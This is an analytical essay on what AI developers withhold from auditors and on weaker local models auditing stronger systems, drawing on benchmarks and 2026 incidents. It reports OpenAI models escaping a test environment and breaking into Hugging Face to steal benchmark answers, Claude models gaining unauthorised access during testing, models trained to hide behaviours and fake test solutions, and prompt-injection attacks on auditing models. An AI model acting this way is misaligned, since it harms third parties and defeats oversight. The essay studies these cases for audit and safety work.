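# Confidentiality and the use of weaker models to audit AI systems

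## What AI developers withhold from auditors, and why

In an AI audit, independent outsiders examine an AI system, or the company that builds it, to check whether the company's claims about safety and security are accurate. They need material the company normally keeps confidential, and companies often share only part of it. Auditors also increasingly use AI models to read what they receive, so a company's secrecy can determine which models they use.

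METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, used internal data and documents from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to study how much AI is speeding up research there. METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

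### Terms and kinds of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of what an organisation does, records, builds and claims. It is meant to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An audit consists of verification, which means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power was used in training, and evaluation, which means measuring the properties of a model or a company.

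The audited system is the AI model, codebase, dataset or company practice that the audit examines. An auditing model is an AI model that reads evidence or tests the audited system for the auditor.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Users of a commercial model rarely have access to its weights. Their programs use an API (application programming interface), which sends text to the developer's servers and returns the model's reply. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and study it. Disputes over access are mostly about closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private.

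How much an auditor can find out depends on the kind of access they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies access as follows.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Run test questions; hunt for prompts that make the model fail |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Use those signals to steer the hunt |
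| White-box | The weights and all internal signals | Study how the model arrives at an output; train it further to bring out dormant abilities; copy it |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, deployment details, results of internal tests | Trace a fault to a dataset or a decision; design better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds. An auditor could read all of a company's training records without ever querying the model. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which is just short of white-box access. The auditor can run any analysis that full white-box access allows but cannot copy the weights. A developer worried about theft has most reason to refuse that copying.

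In practice, a company's own teams have white-box access and few others do. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) place trusted outside auditors at grey-box access, regulators between grey-box and white-box, and academic researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users at black-box. They add that competition is making companies less open about their data and architectures. The access gap is the difference between what a developer can see of its own system and what an auditor is allowed to see. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that its work with outsiders aims to close a gap of this kind.

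### What developers hold back

METR handles confidential material from several AI companies, and how it classifies that material is a fair guide to what counts as sensitive. METR (2026) uses four levels. The lowest covers published results, and the second covers unpublished results from public models. The third covers outputs of unreleased models, any output that includes hidden reasoning, and credentials for models that lack their usual safeguards. The highest covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

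The harm from a leak depends heavily on what is leaked. Stolen weights are the worst case, because they give the thief a working model for good. The developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use, and the thief can train away its built-in refusals. A rival who obtains the architecture, code and training methods would still have to train a model, but could skip the experiments behind them, saving time and computing power. A leak of training data would show rivals what to collect, and would show copyright holders and private individuals what the developer took from them.

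A raw chain of thought is the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. Auditors want it because it is some of the best evidence of why a model did something, but rivals also want it as training material. When METR staff investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, their private report to the company included over a hundred snippets of raw chain of thought. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty of them into METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and the investigators had to paraphrase others.

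Disclosing user conversations would mainly harm the users, who may have typed in medical details, legal troubles or their employer's source code. Internal records can include release dates and the division of computing power between projects, which are useful to competitors. They can also include descriptions of safeguards, which help people who want to break them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to build chemical or biological weapons.

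### The reasons, and the objection to them

Trade secrecy is the most familiar reason, and Anthropic has added a safety argument. White told the committee that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. The second point is consistent with Anthropic's public position, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to slow down. If a developer has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them would speed up everyone, including careless developers. This safety argument seems to me the hardest reason to dismiss.

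It is also hard to check, since a company with purely commercial motives could give the same explanation.

The argument for guarding a model's weights is that a single theft is enough to defeat the protection, and each additional person or machine that holds a copy is another place they could be stolen from. Brundage and colleagues list model theft among the risks that an audit should examine, so an audit that led to a theft would cause one of the harms it was meant to help prevent.

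A rival can also copy much of a model without breaking into the developer's systems. In a method called distillation, the rival asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. This works better when the answers include the reasoning behind them. An evaluator's account can be especially useful for distillation because it may show hidden reasoning or give access to models that the public cannot use. Developers therefore have reason to limit even black-box access.

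Privacy is a different kind of reason for withholding information, because the information belongs to other people. Data-protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limit the purposes for which a company may use personal data. Business customers' contracts often specify who may see their data, and some customers require the developer to keep no record of their prompts, which leaves auditors with no prompts to read. A developer cannot waive these obligations, even if it wants to help an auditor.

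Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, accept that concerns about privacy, security and intellectual property are legitimate. But they argue that these concerns are no longer enough to justify refusing outside scrutiny, because technical tools now let outsiders get answers from data without seeing it.

Critics also complain that secrecy protects a company from embarrassment. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a useful test of this because METR read both the public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had sped up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded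 two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The two versions barely differ in their numbers, but the public version left out the doubt, and it is hard to see how a competitor could have profited from that. Still, the public did learn of the doubt, because Anthropic had let an outsider read the private text. METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted parts.

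Companies have an interest in narrow audits as well as in secrecy. Casper and colleagues cite Google's 2021 lobbying on the EU's AI Act, in which it argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a problem that would remain even if every company acted in good faith. Financial auditors can keep a client's books private because the profession agrees on what the books should look like. There is no such agreement on how to measure the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop standards from judgments if nobody else can inspect the basis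 for them. If that is right, a redaction does more harm in AI than it would in accounting.

### Auditors can leak

Developers have reason to worry about auditors' security. METR has described two incidents of its own from 2026, both of which are easy to overstate or understate.

In March a METR researcher, who had no access to sensitive data, was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app, which the researcher had built with AI-written code, had a flaw that silently disabled the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, asked one of the agents for its API key, and used up about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key worked only for public models. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to limit spending, which is one reason nobody noticed.

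In May, attackers targeted METR, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. They used AI agents to probe its public services and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a database query tool open behind its public transcript viewer. The tool returned public data by default, but a bug also made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database should have contained nothing from sensitive models, but some sensitive outputs had ended up there by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the tool offline.

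The attackers stole an API key for public models and the associated credits. They could in principle also have accessed some outputs from sensitive models. METR believes they did not read these, because although they had probed the same tool in passing, METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. To METR's knowledge, they obtained nothing about architectures, training processes or internal incidents. This is METR's own account, although an outside security firm checked its findings on the March theft.

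The account does not involve model weights, so it provides little evidence about the danger developers fear most. It does show that ordinary mistakes can happen even at an organisation that already kept sensitive data behind information barriers. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones.

Outside testing can also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured.

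### Auditors have secrets too

Evaluators withhold test questions from developers because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer could correct the model's answers on the known cases without fixing the underlying fault. The audit results would then show an improvement that is limited to the test.

Vadlamani and colleagues cite two precedents from other industries. Volkswagen cars recognised emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, and in the 1990s there was a dispute over whether Sun Microsystems had tuned its software to a benchmark called CaffeineMark.

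Some test questions are dangerous in themselves. A government testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon has to write questions that it would rather not show anyone, including the developer. Beers and Toner add that a private auditing firm could have a commercial reason to keep its prompts secret, since it could treat them as intellectual property, much as the developer treats its weights.

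Ordinary audits require either the auditor or the developer to share confidential material. An auditor who tests a model through the developer's API sends every question to the developer's servers, but to run the model on its own machines, the auditor needs the weights. Double-blind tests, in which neither party sees the other's material, are one attempt to solve this problem.

### Why AI models do the reading

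Even an auditor with generous access now has more evidence than people can read. METR's investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents at work, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If each transcript were only one million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than thirty working years to read them all. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and they handed most of the analysis to AI agents.

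Brundage and colleagues also suggest that a model could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for a human auditor to see directly, and pass on only the result. In either use, the audit depends on how good the AI reader is. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the auditing model and the audited system on the task that the audit depends on. It is separate from the access gap, but secrecy can widen both, because the confidential material has to go to whatever computers run the auditing model.

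## How secrecy decides which model does the auditing

The argument that secrecy leaves weaker models auditing stronger ones has five premises:

1. The evidence is too large for people to read.
2. The strongest models run on their developers' servers, so an auditor who uses one discloses the evidence to that developer.
3. The owner of the evidence forbids this, often because that developer is a rival.
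4. The auditor is left with a local model, meaning one that runs inside the boundary that confidential material may not leave, or with the audited company's own model.
5. These models are usually weaker than the system under audit.

The conclusion follows if all five premises hold. Secrecy does make a weaker auditing model more likely, but the owner of the evidence will sometimes accept a confidentiality contract, the best local models are only months behind the frontier, and the audited company's own model may not be behind at all.

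### Volume, servers and permission

Premise 1 is most likely to hold for investigations of AI agents, such as METR's at OpenAI, but it does not hold for every audit. A safety policy or a list of training runs may fill only a few dozen pages, which people can read themselves. People can also read a random sample of a larger set of records. A sample is useful for estimating how common a fault is, but it will probably miss a single serious incident among thousands of harmless records.

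Premise 2 is mostly right. The best public models run on servers that their developers or the developers' cloud partners control, and a model needs readable text to work on. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes a system in which an AI model inspects private files and answers yes-or-no questions about them. The model can be a local one or a remote frontier model, and Rowstron accepts that the remote option means trusting the provider with some of the data.

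Even an auditor who can freely use hosted models could face a capability gap. Developers test models internally before releasing them, so an unreleased model under audit may be stronger than any model available to the public.

Premise 3 is the easiest to weaken. Businesses routinely send confidential material to hosted models under contracts that limit what the provider may do with it. In Rowstron's design, the audited organisation supplies the access key for the remote model, so that its existing confidentiality agreement with the provider also covers the audit. Rowstron still calls the arrangement a significant compromise.

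How much protection a contract gives depends on what the model's provider could do with the secret. Hospital records are of little commercial use to an AI company, so a hospital may reasonably rely on a contract with penalties. But an AI company could learn from a competitor's training methods or raw chains of thought without leaving evidence that the competitor could use in court. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make most of the frontier models an auditor might want, and they compete with each other, so auditing one of them with another's model raises this problem.

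Confidential inference would give an auditor more than a provider's promise to keep the evidence secret. The provider would run its model in an enclave, a hardware-isolated computing environment designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Nvidia is building support for enclaves into its GPUs, the chips that run most large models, and Rowstron expects frontier providers to offer confidential inference soon. If the enclaves work as intended, an auditor could use a rival's model without showing the rival the evidence, and premise 2 would fail along with premise 3.

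Premise 4 groups two very different options, a local open-weight model and the audited company's own model. The open-weight model is independent of the company but probably weaker than its best system. The company's model could be the system under audit or a stronger one, so there would be no capability gap. The difficulty is then whether to trust a company's product to examine the company.

### Local models need not be small

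A local model need not be small, although people often picture one that way and some designs do use small models. Rowstron's example is Llama-8B, which has about eight billion parameters (individual weights). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, has 2.8 trillion according to a Korean news report (Song, 2026), or about 350 times as many.

The obstacle to running such a model locally is the hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi's weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has. An organisation with a reasonable budget can still run models of this class. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own cloud servers with data-centre GPUs. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*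 (2026) reports that it did not use Z.ai's servers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists among the benefits of open weights that an organisation can host the model privately, without sending data back to the company that made it.

Secrecy puts auditors without such hardware at a greater disadvantage. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models that fit on a consumer GPU matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. A year is a long time in this field, so an auditor limited to these models would have good reason to ask the audited company for computing power as well as documents.

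Lower running costs partly offset the weaker model's disadvantage. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models always solved. At list prices, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Costs would differ on an auditor's own machines, but on the same budget a cheaper model could read the evidence twice, or read all of it where a more expensive one could read only a sample.

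### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The most recent measurement is from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports when a public closed-weight model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

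The lag grows until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. An auditor who approves one local model and keeps it for a year will therefore fall further behind than the headline figures. If a client or government forbids Chinese models, the lag nearly doubles, even though a Chinese model running on the auditor's own machines sends nothing to China.

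Other general measurements give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It compares that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate that the lag was 4.4 months and that the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on a separate scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page scored the model 55 in October.

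These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are, because many benchmarks are public and their questions may have ended up in the training data. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow the same pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The tests measure different skills, so contamination may not fully explain why the gap is wider on PortBench. But an audit also presents a model with code and records it has never seen, so I would trust the private test more for judging a model as an auditor.

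Cybersecurity is closer to audit work than school mathematics is, and the lag there is longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on short, self-contained tasks and nearly seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. One of those simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, but they are the better analogy for a long investigation, in which a model has to keep track of a sequence of events. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had not closed the gap.

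Auditing models also need to resist manipulation, since the audited company prepares the files they read and could hide instructions in them. CAISI tried 31 public attacks of this type on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models.

Premise 5 is therefore true of local models when the audited system is at the frontier. Local models lag the frontier by about three months on the most favourable measure and by more than six on several others. If the audited system is older or smaller, it may be no stronger than the best local model. An auditor also cannot infer from the lag in months how many faults the weaker model will overlook, because reading a record of an attack may be much easier than carrying one out.

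### Hugging Face's breach logs

In July 2026 an investigator used a local model to study the work of stronger ones. An intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The dataset exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing system, which let the intruder run code on a Hugging Face server. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July and the end of the intruder's access to 13 July.

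Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents that left a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The security team used its own AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

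Hugging Face's team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so they blocked the team's requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. This kept the attacker data, including the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company's systems, which Hugging Face called "a second benefit".

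At that point Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with their usual refusals reduced. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to steal them.

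GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker than the models it audited. In CAISI's tests, its cyber skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On ExploitBench, which tests building working attacks from known flaws, it scored 21%, while GPT-5.5, which is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 41%. GLM-5.2 was still good enough to be useful. Neither company compared its analysis with a stronger model's in the July posts, so the case doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 missed.

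Hugging Face switched models because the outside providers' safeguards forced it to. It had been willing to send those providers attack data, so premise 3 was false in this case, and confidentiality was an added benefit of the switch. The case therefore doesn't prove that secrecy forces investigators to use weaker models. Hugging Face was also investigating its own systems, so it didn't have an outside auditor's trouble getting evidence.

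Refusals and confidentiality need different remedies. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the hosted models were capable of the work and that the refusal depended on what the provider could verify. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, proposes that investigators send proof of who they are and where their logs came from, so that a provider can make a narrow exception. OpenAI soon did something similar when it added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved security teams wider use of its models. CAISI measured the abilities of several American models on versions without their system-level safeguards. Such exceptions solve the problem of refusals, but they do not help an owner who does not want the provider to see the logs.

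Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, gave a different reason for preferring open models. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Delangue's business depends on open models, but an auditor also benefits from not needing permission, particularly from a company that might turn out to be involved. If an OpenAI model had accepted the logs, it would have been examining an attack by other OpenAI models, and Hugging Face would not have known about the conflict of interest.

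### When confidentiality is the only obstacle

A clean test of premise 3 would be a case where confidentiality alone stopped an auditor from using a stronger hosted model that was available and whose provider would have accepted the requests. Hugging Face's experience does not meet these conditions. Digital forensics, the study of computers and logs after a crime or breach, comes closer. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia calls privacy probably one of the biggest reasons for investigators to run local models. The practice is common enough that DeGrazia teaches a course on it for the SANS Institute, a security training company.

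But DeGrazia also mentions lower costs and freedom from providers' content restrictions, recommends commercial models for some jobs, and describes no investigation in which privacy alone decided the choice of model. Code reviewers, litigators and government agencies have similar duties of secrecy and may well have faced the same problem, but it is unclear how often confidentiality alone has led any of them to use a weaker model. The evidence so far supports the argument better as an account of the incentives than as a description of what auditors usually do.

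### Four routes compared

An auditor with more evidence than time has four basic options.

| Route | Strength | Leakage | Independence from the audited company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local open-weight model | Three to seven months behind the best public models on most recent measures; further behind on modest hardware | None to the model's developer; whoever runs the machines may see the evidence | High if the auditor chooses the model and controls the machines |
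| Audited company's own model | Can match or exceed the audited system | No new party sees the evidence, but the company may see the auditor's questions | Low, because the company controls the model |
| Third party's hosted model under contract | The best public models, unless their safeguards refuse the material | The provider receives the evidence and promises not to misuse it | High, though the provider may be a rival with an interest in the result |
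| People only | Expert judgment, but far too slow to read everything | Only what the readers remember, note down or disclose | High if the company does not choose the readers |

Where a local model runs matters almost as much as which model it is. If the auditor takes the evidence to its own machines, the developer has to trust the auditor's security. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the evidence stays with the developer, but the developer could watch what the auditor asks or even alter the model, so the auditor needs some way to confirm that the machine is running the model it chose.

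Using the audited company's own model is attractive when the evidence cannot leave the company, and METR used an OpenAI model for its investigation at OpenAI. An auditor can partly guard against that model favouring its maker by running an open-weight model over the same material and having people read the passages where the two disagree. This does not catch mistakes that both models make, and OpenMined warns that independently built models share some weaknesses.

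A contract with a third-party provider makes most sense when the provider does not compete with the audited organisation. It may well be the best of the four options for auditing a bank's lending model, since the bank gets a frontier model as its auditor and shares its secrets with a company that has little use for them. If the audited organisation is a frontier developer, the same contract would give the evidence to a competitor.

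Auditors can also combine local and hosted models. OpenMined imagines a recruitment service that uses a local open-weight model to extract information from confidential applications and sends only selected tasks to an American frontier model. An auditor could do the same with a developer's records, using the local model to remove secrets and pick out passages for a stronger hosted model to examine. The developer would have to trust the local model to catch every secret. The auditor would have to trust it to recognise what was important, because the stronger model would see only the passages that the weaker one picked out.

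## What a weaker auditing model misses

The capability gap between two models depends on the task, and general rankings are a poor guide to the gap on a particular one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, had the best published score of seven models on a coding test called DeepSWE. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested the same seven models on finding unknown security flaws in Windows. DeepSeek's model found 19 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116, so an auditor who chose a model for this task by its coding score would have chosen badly.

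### Intelligence problems and access problems

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company trained a model on its customers' private conversations. The company hands over the code that filters out those conversations, but a subtle bug lets one in a thousand through. This is an intelligence problem, because everything the auditor needs is in the code and a more capable auditor would find the bug. Now suppose the filter works, but the company also trained on a second, undisclosed dataset. This is an access problem, because reading the code more skillfully won't reveal that dataset and the auditor needs more information.

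Either problem can lead an auditor to report that nothing is wrong, but they need different fixes. A stronger model doesn't reveal a hidden dataset, and opening more files doesn't help if the model has already read the faulty line and missed the error.

Kim and colleagues' experiment shows both effects in one setting. Each model worked as an agent on twelve components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. It had the compiled program, a disassembler (which turns machine code into a readable form), a debugger and two isolated virtual machines for experiments, but no source code or hint of where to look. For each flaw it claimed, it had to supply a program that crashed the machine and explain the cause. An automated judge replayed the crashes on fresh machines and removed duplicates. Each model could write up to three million tokens per component.

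| Model | Weights | Distinct flaws found | Share of its reports that were valid and new | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 116 | 84% | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 56 | 86% | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 25 | 60% | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 19 | 79% | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 15 | 47% | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 13 | 50% | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 4 | 57% | $23 |

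The open-weight models often looked in the right place. The seven models together found flaws in 154 functions, which are blocks of code that each do one job. GLM 5.3 opened 113 of these functions and reported flaws in 13, while Claude Opus 5 opened only 90 and reported flaws in 52. GLM usually failed to recognise the flaws in the code it opened, which is an intelligence problem.

To measure the effect of missing information, Kim and colleagues removed the names that Microsoft's programmers had given to functions and data. With the names, GPT-6 Sol found an average of 70 flaws on a budget of two million tokens per component. Without them it found 44, or 37% fewer. That is still more than twice what DeepSeek's model found with the names and a larger budget. On this task, the capability gap reduced the number of flaws found by more than the missing names did. But the researchers ran the test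 without names only once, and a worse access gap could easily have a larger effect than the capability gap, even if an auditor can partly make up for missing access with more data or computing power.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the open-weight models, because all three ran inside Codex, a coding tool that OpenAI builds for its own models. Ten of Kimi's 16 rejected reports failed only because their test programs took too long to build. Closed weights don't guarantee a strong auditor either, since GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheap model, came last.

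### Why a weaker model can still audit a stronger one

Finding a fault in a piece of work often takes less ability than doing the work. That is probably why GLM-5.2 could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face, even though stronger OpenAI models carried it out.

Small models do surprisingly well once someone has found the right passage for them. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of cheap models on real security flaws discovered by AI, grew out of an earlier experiment of this kind. The experimenters isolated the relevant code and gave it to open-weight models that use only three to five billion parameters at a time. These models recovered much of the published analysis of several flaws that frontier models were known for finding.

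An auditor seldom has that help. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 models whole code repositories, each containing a flaw that its maintainers later fixed. Each model received a general description of the type of flaw, could run up to 15 commands to search the files, and then had to name the faulty ones. Answers received an F1 score, which combines the share of named files that were correct with the share of faulty files that the model named, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.5 led with 0.229 and GLM-5.2 scored 0.186. For 38.4% of the flaws, no model named a correct file.

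Strong models fail at the search as well as weak ones, and on this test the weaker model, GLM-5.2, did not do much worse than GPT-5.5. All 500 searches cost $12.50 with GLM-5.2 and $141 with GPT-5.5, so an auditor could run GLM-5.2 eleven times for the same money.

Training a small model for the exact job can almost close the gap. Antares-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that specialises in locating flaws, scored 0.223, just behind GPT-5.5. A model of that size runs on modest hardware, so an auditor could use it almost anywhere the evidence is. However, it has a serious problem with false alarms.

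The gap also varies between open-weight models. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Claude detected the most flaws and two Qwen models the fewest, but the open-weight MiniMax did about as well as Gemini and Codex. All of them missed the same flaw in one plugin.

Good tools and more time help too. When Kim and colleagues removed the disassembler's functions, even GPT-6 Sol found 67% fewer flaws, so an auditor with a weaker model should be especially reluctant to work without good tools. Kimi K3 found eight of its 15 flaws in the last third of its budget. But extra time does not reliably let a weaker model catch up. In the last third of their budgets, GPT-6 Sol found 43 more flaws and DeepSeek's model found two.

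Repeating an audit reduces the effect of chance on its score. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleAudit, a tool for organisations, such as Norwegian public agencies, that may be unable to send their data to an outside provider. One model, the auditor, talks to the model under test, and another, the judge, grades the conversation for severity. For models with their safety training intact, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. With nine runs, the difference fell to 0.9 points.

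Averaging cannot correct a judge that is consistently too lenient. Gautam and colleagues measured how often local judges rated conversations as minor or harmless when GPT-5 had rated them as severe failures. The rate was 44% for a judge with four billion parameters and about 10% for judges with 35 billion and 122 billion. GPT-5 disagreed with its own earlier ratings in 4% of cases. A mid-sized local model was therefore nearly good enough for this job, but a very small one was far too lenient to use. Because the reference was GPT-5's own ratings, these rates don't include failures that GPT-5 also missed.

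The experiment also did not test auditors or judges weaker than the target model, because Gautam and colleagues assumed that weaker ones would be unreliable. They found that an auditor can be too strong for some purposes. GPT-5 pushed even the safe models to such low scores that the differences between them disappeared. That is a drawback for an agency choosing between two products, but hardly one for an auditor who wants to know the worst a model can do.

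### Long tasks and small errors

A model that is slightly less accurate at each step can be much less reliable over a whole audit. If a model gets each of ten steps right 96% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it gets all ten right about 66% of the time. At 88% per step, it gets all ten right about 28% of the time.

Results from financial auditing are similar. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 45 tasks, with eight attempts at each, and graded the work against a list of criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 96% of the available credit on average, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned 88%. These averages make the models look closer than they are, because Opus satisfied every criterion in 69% of attempts, compared with 33% for DeepSeek's model and 29% for Kimi K3.

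Even the best model was inconsistent. Opus passed all eight attempts on only 44% of the tasks.

An attempt with DeepSeek's model cost 14 cents and one with Opus cost $3.30, so an auditor could buy more than twenty DeepSeek attempts for the price of one Opus attempt. At least one of the twenty would probably be entirely correct, but to identify it the auditor would need either a reliable way to check the answers or an expert to read all twenty. In Kim and colleagues' Windows test, a crash served as that check, but there is no comparable way to check whether a model has correctly summarised a month of a company's safety decisions.

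### Systems that conceal

An audited model may also have learned to hide what the auditor is looking for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

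With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Averaged across all the tools, the success rate depended heavily on the targets' training, falling from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the group with the most effective training in concealment. On that last group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

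Some of the failures were plainly failures of intelligence. One target became steadily more excitable as a conversation went on. The investigator had summaries of earlier conversations that directly described the rising enthusiasm, but it concluded that the target was a flatterer. Another target secretly faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool for reading the target's internal signals pointed to the formats used in programming contests, but the investigator asked the target some general questions about coding and missed the connection.

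Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis against the evidence but hard to think of the right one. The argument that auditing is easier than the work under audit therefore holds when the auditor knows what to look for, such as whether a company used a particular dataset. But in an open-ended investigation, the auditor also has to work out what to suspect, and a weaker model may never do so.

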